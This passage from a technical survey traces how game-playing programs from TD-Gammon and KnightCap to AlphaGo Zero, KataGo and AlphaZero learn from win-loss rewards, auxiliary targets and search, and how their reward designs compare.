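In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) removed temporal-difference learning to test how much of TD-Gammon's success depended on it. Their network had nearly the same input as Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. Their program added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger. The two networks played pairs of games with the same dice and the order of play reversed to reduce luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. It later required five wins out of six, and then seven out of eight.

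This method, hill-climbing, uses only the total number of wins and doesn't assign credit to individual moves. After 100,000 rounds the champion nevertheless won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one of the new players was competitive. All ten were competitive when the program raised the required number of wins only once challengers were succeeding often enough.

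Pollack and Blair conclude that backgammon and self-play contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than the learning algorithm did. In games their final network played against itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the opposing checkers could still hit or block each other, so the next move could usually still affect the result. In many other tasks, one early mistake puts the reward out of reach, and the learner gains nothing from the rest of the attempt. Backgammon also has no draws, so two copies of a program cannot settle into drawing with each other.

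They also tested different opponents. When the champion and challenger each played a fixed weak opponent, learning was quick at first and then slowed as wins became routine. Against a fixed strong opponent, learning was slow until the learners began to win. Playing the challenger against the champion worked better than using either fixed opponent, because the chance of winning stayed near one half.

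Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the two methods had not reached the same level. Against Pubeval, his raw-input networks from 1992 won 51% of games with 10 hidden units, 56% with 20, and 60% with 40. The 20-unit network is the fair comparison with the hill-climbing network, which was almost the same size and won 40–45%. Tesauro put the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

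He suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs. Pubeval consists of two such sums, one for races and one for everything else, and hill-climbing could not match it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With such small weights, σ is almost a straight line, so the hidden units add almost nothing to a weighted sum.

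Tesauro's measurements refute the claim that the results were similar, but they do not refute much of the argument about the game. A crude method with no credit assignment learned to play fairly well, and he agreed that this was surprising. The failure of one kind of hill-climbing also does not rule out every method based on variation and selection. *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports in its abstract that a player bred by genetic programming, which varies and selects whole programs, won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. Hill-climbing and TD-Gammon both learned only from the results of games, so the dispute is about how to learn from those results.

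### Learned evaluations in chess

Chess lacks most of the features of backgammon that Tesauro and his critics thought had helped TD-Gammon. It has no dice, it allows draws, and the value of a piece depends heavily on where the other pieces stand. Tesauro warned that a program using a simple weighted sum of the raw board might play chess worse than a beginner. Most researchers who tried to learn a chess evaluation from game results therefore built in more human knowledge than TD-Gammon had needed.

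NeuroChess, which Thrun describes in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, evaluated positions with a neural network and learned from game results scored 1, 0 or −1. Berliner, the author of BKG, supplied the network's 175 handcrafted input features. Thrun trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the position two half-moves later, and used it to estimate which features mattered. Training games began with moves from expert games, and NeuroChess finished them by playing itself. It used the search from GNU-Chess. When both programs searched two half-moves ahead, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, about 13%. When GNU-Chess searched four half-moves ahead, NeuroChess won only 11.

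Two of Thrun's difficulties show why the final reward was hard to use. First, the network could learn to predict 0 for every position, a version of the useless solution that Samuel had worried about. Only a win or a loss at the end of a game contradicts this prediction, so Thrun had to multiply the learning rate for final results by 20 to prevent it. Second, learning failed completely unless he discounted later results slightly.

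Because NeuroChess trained on expert games, it often moved its queen to the centre in the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. Grandmasters tend to put a queen there only when it is safe, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning, and the network learned to rate a central queen highly whether or not it was safe. More self-play removed the fault but made training much slower.

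Beal and Smith attempted less, since their program learned only the values of the pieces. People had already decided that it should count pieces, and it relied on a conventional search for everything else.

In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver also started from a conventional program. They argued that a chess program has to search deeply to avoid tactical mistakes, so it needs an evaluation it can calculate quickly. KnightCap's evaluation was a weighted sum of handcrafted features. Initially, a pawn was worth 1, a knight or bishop 4, a rook 6 and a queen 12, and every other weight was zero.

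KnightCap adapted TD(λ) to search. A search returns the score of the position at the end of the best line it finds, not of the position on the board. KnightCap therefore compared these end positions from one move to the next and adjusted the weights of the features in them. Baxter and colleagues called this method TDLeaf(λ). They also made the program ignore a rise in its score unless it had predicted the opponent's move, since the rise might only mean that the opponent had blundered.

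KnightCap learned from games on an internet chess server, because the researchers expected self-play to settle too early on a narrow style. In 308 games over three days, its rating rose from about 1650, the level of a moderate club player, to 2150, which is master level. TD-Gammon trained on hundreds of thousands of games, but KnightCap began with sensible piece values, a full search and features that other people had found useful, so it only had to learn the remaining weights. Its varied opponents also exposed it to a wide range of positions, as dice do in backgammon.

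Meep, a program that beat international masters, learned without initial piece values or outside opponents. It still used handcrafted features and relied on alpha-beta search during learning, training on positions throughout the search tree.

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that formed its own features. The input still went beyond a list of pieces and squares, with maps of where pieces could move and of the least valuable attacker and defender of each square. Lai kept the standard search methods but chose which lines to extend by their estimated probability, not by depth alone. A second network estimated how likely each move was to be the best, and the best move was among its top three choices 70% of the time.

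Lai reports that Giraffe's evaluation was comparable to those of the leading engines, which contained thousands of lines of handwritten rules. But the complete program played at about the level of an international master, when the best engines were already stronger than any human player. A program with a good evaluation can still be weak if the evaluation takes too long to calculate. Thrun had the same problem twenty years earlier, when his network took about a hundred times as long to score a position as a fast weighted sum like the one in GNU-Chess.

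## AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and Go

Go programmers could not copy the design of the chess engines, because nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, and a player who surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. When play ends, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Komi is usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws.

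A chess program can stop its search at a quiet position and count the pieces. Coulom explained in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that most Go positions remain unsettled even when neither side can capture anything. The methods of chess programs failed to produce a Go player stronger than experienced people even on a 9×9 board, where Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves per position.

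Go has a natural score, so a designer can reward the margin of victory, which is much closer to the real goal than captured pieces are in chess. Go programmers have tried both this reward and a win-loss-only one, so Go provides some evidence on which works better.

### AlphaGo and its human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls these versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

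For AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts. The network then played against itself, and policy-gradient reinforcement learning made the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of these self-play games. During a match, a search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to judge the resulting positions. The search also judged positions with fast rollouts, much as backgammon analysts do.

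AlphaGo's reward already depended only on wins and losses. The main change in AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was that it did not train on human games.

### The search

AlphaGo Zero replaces AlphaGo's two neural networks with one. The network takes as input where the stones stood on each of the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 intersections and passing), and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the value of the position for the player to move.

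Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that examines promising moves more often than others and averages the values of the positions they lead to. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree by choosing, at every step, the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Here N is the number of earlier simulations that tried this move, Q is the average value they found, and ΣN is the total of N over all moves in the position. P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves with a high P but few simulations, and it shrinks as N grows.

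Suppose a position has three legal moves, the program has run 16 simulations from it, and k is 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The program tries B in the next simulation. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it to get p and v. It then updates the averages of all the moves on the path. If v is −0.20 for the player choosing B, the average for B falls from 0.20 to (3 × 0.20 − 0.20) / 4 = 0.10. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program scores the final position by the rules.

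After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. If move A has 400 visits, B has 1,160 and C has 40, then π is 0.25 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.025 for C. The network had given A the highest probability, but the search gives B the highest because it has looked further ahead.

### A game and its two targets

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game in this way. At the end, the rules decide the winner, and the program stores every position with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

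l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises the value estimate for its distance from the result. With v = 0.10, it is 0.81 if the player won and 1.21 if the player lost. The next term, −π · log p, multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and negates the sum. For the three moves above it is 1.06, and its minimum is 0.67, when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term, with c = 0.0001, keeps the weights small so that the network does not merely memorise its training games.

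AlphaGo Zero receives a reward only once per game, but its search provides a full set of move probabilities to learn from at every position. A 250-move game gives the network 250 search results and the same outcome z repeated 250 times. The search results don't depend on who won. In the policy-gradient step of the first AlphaGo, a good move in a lost game became less likely, and only averaging over many games could correct this. AlphaGo Zero can learn from such a move immediately because the search has compared it with the alternatives in the same position, which removes much of the difficulty of credit assignment.

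None of this adds a new goal, because the search prefers a move only if it leads to positions with higher estimated values, and the network learns those values from z. At the start of training, the estimates are random and the search is nearly worthless, except close to the end of the game, where simulations can reach final positions. As the estimates improve, the search finds better moves earlier in the game, and the results of the new games improve the estimates further. Silver and colleagues describe this as policy iteration, an old method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and using those estimates to find a better one.

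The method depends on a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero can try 1,600 continuations before each move because the rules of Go specify exactly what position follows from any move. The rules also let the program score any finished game without asking a person.

### Keeping the games varied and the player improving

Go has no dice to vary the games, as backgammon does, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness to self-play. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chooses each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and afterwards it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

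Only the best network so far produces training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the current network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about once in 40 attempts. Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing program for backgammon used a similar test.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they left in the program. They gave it the rules, including how to score a finished game. The network's layers match the grid of the board, and the training uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Unlike all earlier programs, this one had no rule against a player filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. The researchers also tuned the search settings automatically.

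### The two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, both times from random weights.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

A residual block is a group of layers whose output the network adds to the group's input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. In their match, each side had two hours of thinking time, as in the games with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's AI chips, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

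AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm, network architecture and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master is evidence that a program can do without this human knowledge. Both programs learned from wins and losses, so the match did not test the effect of a different reward.

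Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's power mainly to the new algorithm, and say it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The research paper also tested the effect of the network's design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and used each with the same search. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with residual blocks added more than 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In a separate tournament, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, which was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. The architecture gains can't simply be subtracted from that difference, because the figures come from different networks and time limits, but a large part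 of the improvement probably came from architecture.

Search mattered even more. When the fully trained network simply played the move with the highest p, without looking ahead, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. A win-loss-only reward may have been enough to define the task, but a network trained with it needed search to reach AlphaGo Zero's famous level of play.

### Learning from human moves

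Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. Its training target assigned a probability of 1 to the human player's move instead of using search probabilities. On a separate set of professional games, this network ranked the professional's move first in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network and 51.3% for its 40-block network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

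Tesauro had found a similar pattern in backgammon, where the self-taught network beat an identical one trained on expert moves. In both cases, the experts' moves were useful examples but an imperfect target, because a network trained to match a professional also learns the professional's mistakes and is not rewarded for finding a better move. The AlphaGo Zero comparison does not isolate this effect, though, because AlphaGo Zero could also generate new games at its current level, while the collection of human games stayed the same.

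AlphaGo Zero discovered many well-known Go ideas on its own, including standard corner sequences called joseki, and later dropped some of these sequences for previously unknown variations. It learned about ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence and could judge which groups would live or die. Captures probably help win games between very weak players, so it makes sense for an early network to value them. As the opposition improved, the results no longer supported that estimate and the network could change it, whereas a reward for captures could have kept it pursuing them.

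### Indifference to the margin

In a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training, White won by half a point. This earned the same reward as a win by 50 points would have. A program with this reward will give up ten points to raise its chance of winning from 99.0% to 99.1%. If several moves seem certain to win, the reward does not favor the one that gains the most territory.

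Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, write that Go programs rewarded only for winning play suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by small margins. This isn't a fault in a tournament, where only the result counts, but it is a nuisance for someone using the program to study the endgame, because the recommended move may lose several points.

Playing badly from behind is more serious, because it can cost the program games. In a handicap game, the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board, and the stronger player usually has to wait for mistakes to win. According to endnotes in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, AlphaZero-style programs without a second signal such as the score "lose any idea of how to play" when every move seems almost certain to lose.

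Monte Carlo tree search plays unreasonable moves in Go when one side is far ahead or behind, partly because of noise. Suppose a program compares two moves by playing 1,000 random games after each. In an even position, the better move might win 55% of its games and the worse one 45%. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so the program will almost always choose correctly. In a hopeless position, the figures might be 1.0% and 0.5%. The better move still wins twice as often, but the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, so the program will often choose the worse move. Baudiš (2011) gives this low signal-to-noise ratio as the reason for the unreasonable moves.

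Self-play adds another difficulty, because the program's values estimate its chances against an opponent as strong as itself, which would hardly ever lose with a large handicap in its favor. The human opponent is much weaker, and some moves would give them far more chances to go wrong than others. A reward for winning is still correct in this game, but the program learned its values by playing against itself.

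### Programs that counted points

Long before AlphaGo, Go programmers had argued about whether a program should maximise its points or its probability of winning. Chen (2004) observed that the evaluation functions of Go programs almost always estimated territory, which the programs tried to maximise. He wrote that a program in a tournament should maximise its probability of winning instead, though maximising territory would make sense if players were gambling at a dollar a point.

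Maximising the chance of winning and maximising the average points margin can lead to different moves. Suppose move A wins by 0.5 points in 90% of games and loses by 5.5 in the rest. Its average margin is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. Move B wins by 60.5 points in 20% of games and loses by 10.5 in the other 80%, for an average of 12.1 − 8.4 = +3.7. A program that maximises points would choose B and lose four games in five.

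This matters particularly in Monte Carlo programs, because they average over many simulated games, and one huge win can outweigh several narrow losses. The early programs had no neural network to judge positions, so they played random moves to the end of the game and used the final results. Rémi Coulom's first version of Crazy Stone, which introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, used the score in points as the value of each simulated game. It won a small tournament on the 9×9 board, though Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main reasons.

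By the following year, Crazy Stone was choosing the move with the best winning rate. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, sums up the resulting style as "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". Other programs also counted only wins. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes how a simple program of this kind records 1 for a win or 0 for a loss and discards everything else about the simulated game. MoGo was the first program to reach dan (master) level on the 9×9 board, according to Gelly and Silver's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*.

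Morandin and colleagues say the score difference is known to be a less robust reward, citing work from 2006 and 2007, and that the strongest programs have generally counted wins since then. The reasoning is convincing, but the history of Crazy Stone does not show how large the effect is, because Coulom's slides report no match between a version that counted points and one that counted wins. Other changes clearly had large effects. On the full board, tree search alone reached about 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, while a version that also used patterns learned from human games reached 2 kyu, close to the master ranks. Both versions chose moves by winning rate.

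### Moving the finishing line

Programmers can also address the problems of ignoring the winning margin without rewarding points. One method, dynamic komi, gives the player who is behind extra points during the search only, so that the simulated games are close again. A move that gains territory then turns some simulated losses into wins. In a note on Baudiš's article, Althöfer also discusses versions in which a person adjusts the komi.

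Morandin and colleagues built this idea into the network of their program SAI. Where AlphaGo Zero has a single value estimate, SAI has two numbers: α, the expected lead on the board, and β, which controls how sharply the chance of winning depends on the score. If x is the player's bonus, including any komi, the estimated probability of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))).

Suppose a player is winning by 4.5 points after komi, and a tempting move would lose one of those points. With β = 3, the chance of winning is 99.9999% after the best move and 99.997% after the tempting one, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the program subtracts four points from the player's score, the chances become 82% and 18%, and the best move is obvious. SAI averages its estimates over a range of such hypothetical bonuses or penalties.

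To teach the network about different margins, SAI branched some of its self-play games. It returned to a position where one side was well ahead, changed the komi to make the position even, and played on. The reward was still the result of the game, but in some of these games a player now needed a ten-point lead to win.

Morandin and colleagues tested SAI on a 7×7 board, using five positions in which the player to move could win in more than one way. In two positions, SAI's networks chose the highest-scoring move more than 90% of the time even when they maximised the ordinary chance of winning. In the other three, they chose that move more often as the imaginary penalties grew. The board was too small to test whether SAI would win by larger margins against weak opponents.

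### KataGo's extra predictions

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu developed with the help of the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) starts from AlphaZero's method and identifies the shortage of results as one of that method's main weaknesses, because the network has to learn to estimate values from "only one noisy binary result per entire game".

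KataGo gets more training signal from each game by also predicting the details that determine the winner. Besides the winner, its network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end and what the final score difference will be. These are auxiliary targets, meaning that the network is trained to predict them but the program isn't rewarded for achieving them. On a full-size board, each finished game provides 361 ownership labels in addition to one for the winner. The loss function gives the average error over these points the same weight as the error on the result.

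Suppose KataGo loses because it wrongly predicted that a group in one corner was safe. If the network is trained only on the loss, the training signal doesn't identify whether the error was in the corner, the centre or somewhere else. The ownership target shows that its predictions were about right everywhere except in the corner, so training mainly corrects the prediction that was wrong. Wu suggests more generally that when a result is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help.

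The ownership target speeds up credit assignment without rewarding the program for holding territory in any particular place. It is therefore as compatible with Sutton and Barto's maxim as TD-Gammon's handcrafted features were.

Wu also increased the number of game results KataGo could learn from. AlphaZero spent about the same effort searching on every move, but KataGo did a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest. At first, a full search used 600 simulations and a quick one used 100, for an average of 225 per turn. KataGo could therefore play more than twice as many games with the same amount of computing as a program that always used 600. KataGo learned move probabilities only from the full searches.

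Wu measured the effect of each technique by repeating about two days of training without it. The last column shows how much faster the complete program reached the same rating.

| Component removed | Elo after two days | Speed-up from the component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | – |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1168 | 1.55× |
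| Mixing full and quick searches | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration and cleaned-up move targets | 1276 | 1.25× |

Global pooling lets each part of the network use information from the whole board. The Go-specific inputs include how many empty points border each group and whether a ladder would capture it. AlphaGo Zero had been slow to discover ladders. Forced exploration gives some moves a minimum number of simulations during search, and KataGo then removes most of these extra simulations from the training target so that the network does not learn to play bad moves.

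In its main run, KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, a total of about 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, used about 74 processor-years. With 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF. Wu estimates that KataGo reduced the overall computation needed by a factor of about 50. The speed-ups in the table multiply to only 9.1, which he thinks is an underestimate because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from engineering.

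These efficiency gains show that learning from a win-loss-only reward can take a lot of computation even when the reward specifies the task correctly. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games on DeepMind's hardware. Wu had much less computing power and made up for it partly by extracting more information from each game.

### KataGo's score bonus

Unlike most self-taught Go programs, KataGo also seeks points. Its search maximises the sum of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss and a bonus that depends on the final score difference, x:

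c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b).

Here π is the usual constant, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent flattens for large differences, so the bonus mainly encourages small, likely gains near the expected score. Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. He introduced the bonus to make KataGo better at handicap games and more useful for analysing human games. Schmidt and colleagues describe the bonus as an ad hoc, hand-tuned curve that works well in practice.

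The bonus changes the program's objective. With c = 0.4, the bonus stays between −0.4 and +0.4, so every win is still worth more than every loss. But the program maximises an average, as in the chess example with a large reward for winning. Suppose KataGo predicts a 20-point win on a full-size board. A win by 20.5 is worth about 1.01, a win by 0.5 about 0.80, and a loss by 0.5 about −1.21. KataGo would choose a 91% chance of winning by 20.5, with a 9% chance of losing by 0.5, over a certain win by half a point, whereas a program rewarded only for winning would choose the certain win.

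It is harder to say whether this trade makes KataGo stronger. Jane Street's first announcement of KataGo, also titled *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, says that seeking points as a secondary objective accelerated learning, as far as Wu had been able to test. The bonus is not among the components he removed one at a time in his later paper. The 1.65-fold speed-up from the ownership and score targets may include some of the bonus's effect, because the bonus depends on the predicted score and could not have worked properly without the score target.

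The benefit of KataGo's score bonus is clearer in handicap games, where it lets the program compare moves that all seem to lose. Jane Street reports that KataGo became one of the more popular programs online because it finds strong moves even when far behind, which ELF and other AlphaZero-style programs do poorly. SAI's imaginary komi could in principle also help compare such moves while still counting only wins, so KataGo's success does not prove that a Go program needs a reward for points.

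### Positions that self-play misses

Even very strong Go programs can fail in positions that rarely come up in their own games. One famous problem, the 120th in a Japanese collection from 1713, involves an enormous fight in which a single early choice can matter 100 moves later. Programs such as KataGo almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. Wu therefore trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem. Because he wanted to find the best possible score, he set the komi to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so a player had to get the score exactly right to win.

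In the last few days of training, KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution. It also suggested new moves that would turn a three-point win for Black into a one- or two-point win for White. Early human analysis seemed to support these moves but was not conclusive. Its ordinary training had already rewarded KataGo for winning, and to master this problem it mainly needed to practise the right positions.

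An opponent can also lead a program into such positions deliberately. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained programs to beat KataGo. Their most successful attack captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring, and it can work even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts the attacking programs' win rate at over 97% and notes that human amateurs easily beat these programs. Both KataGo's win-loss reward and its score bonus penalise losing such a group, so the fault lies in what KataGo learned about these positions. KataGo's developers have since added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*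 (2024) reports that a new ring attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, and that another won 56% against the May 2024 network even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made the attack harder, although people can still handle these shapes easily.

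## AlphaZero, Stockfish and chess

AlphaZero needed only a few changes to AlphaGo Zero's method to learn chess. Chess has many draws, unlike Go with a half-point komi, so AlphaZero scores a draw as 0 and its network estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, but AlphaZero does not, because pawns only move forwards and castling differs between kingside and queenside. AlphaZero also drops the 400-game test for new networks, so training games always use the newest weights. Each search in training runs 800 simulations, half as many as in AlphaGo Zero.

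DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, with the same network architecture and almost the same settings. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), only the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the learning rate differed. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, but this did not seem to hurt its play. It won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

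### What people still supplied

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero starts with exact knowledge of the rules, which its search uses in every simulation. Its designers also matched the network to the board, with an input of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand and two record whether the position has occurred before. The other seven grids give the side to move, the move number, castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which matters because 50 such moves make a draw.

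The output has 73 grids, one for each way a piece can leave a square: 56 for moves along a line, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves, and the program gives the illegal ones a probability of zero. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves, which worked almost as well but trained slightly more slowly. They scaled the exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws.

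None of this indicates that a queen is worth more than a pawn. The program had to learn that from the results of its training games, although not every game ended in checkmate or a draw. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a later training run in which, in 80% of games, a player resigned if the program put its expected score at 5% or less. When a game ended this way, its result depended partly on the program's own estimate. The program played the other 20% to the end, which kept its estimates tied to real results.

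### How much 44 million results can teach

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. In that time, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs played 44 million games, or about 1,400 a second, while a few dozen newer ones trained the network. In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 steps, or four hours.

The results of these games contained little information. A result with three equally likely outcomes carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 44 million results carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. The true total is lower because wins, draws and losses were not equally common and the games resembled one another. The network that McGrath and colleagues describe has about 22 million weights in its main layers, which leaves roughly three bits per weight. Tesauro had guessed that a backgammon network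 might need four to eight bits per weight. The comparison is loose, since networks often work well with more weights than their data seems to justify, but it suggests that AlphaZero learned from more than the results.

Much of the rest came from search, as it had for AlphaGo Zero. The 700,000 training steps used 2.9 billion positions, about 65 per game, and each position came with the visit counts from a search. In principle, the rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, and a search works out a small part of what they imply.

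### Two matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero played its best-known match against Stockfish for the 2017 preprint. DeepMind organised a longer match under different conditions for the 2018 *Science* paper.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
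| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

These scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. The leads look modest beside 155 wins and 6 losses because most games between strong chess programs are draws. AlphaZero's unbeaten record covers only the main match of 2017. For the same preprint, the programs played another 1,200 games from twelve popular human openings, and AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

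Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the 2017 match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. One complaint was that DeepMind gave it only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already searched so that it does not repeat the work when it reaches them by another order of moves. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion in its one minute per move, which is about four for every byte of the table.

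Another complaint was the fixed time of one minute per move. Stockfish normally varies its time per move, and its developers had worked hard on making it spend more time on critical moves. The critics also pointed out that the version of Stockfish was a year old, that it played without its opening book, and that the two programs ran on very different hardware.

The 2018 match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish had the same time limits and 44 cores as in the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which it had won, and a 32-gigabyte hash table, according to the paper's supplement. AlphaZero also won by a large margin in all of DeepMind's further matches, which were against the newest development version as of January 2018, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship. Its lead in the main match was smaller than in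 2017, as one would expect if the 2017 conditions had hurt Stockfish. But the time limit, memory and hardware all changed together, so the results don't show how much each mattered.

No machine could have been fair to both programs, because AlphaZero was designed for TPUs and Stockfish could not use them. A time handicap is more informative than equal hardware. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so it would have won on hardware a tenth as fast. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

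### Shogi

AlphaZero won more decisively in shogi, which is played on a 9×9 board and lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, that year's computer world champion. In the longer 2018 match, it won 91.2% of games overall and 98.2% when it moved first. It also won under the faster time limits of the computer championship and against another strong program. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it won 46% of the games.

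Shogi programmers already used machine learning, so AlphaZero's contest with their programs was not simply one between learned and handwritten evaluation. Silver and colleagues describe an evaluation function with a million features, whose weights Kaneko and Hoki trained to pick the moves of human experts. The program that won the 2013 computer shogi championship used this function.

### A game won from six points behind

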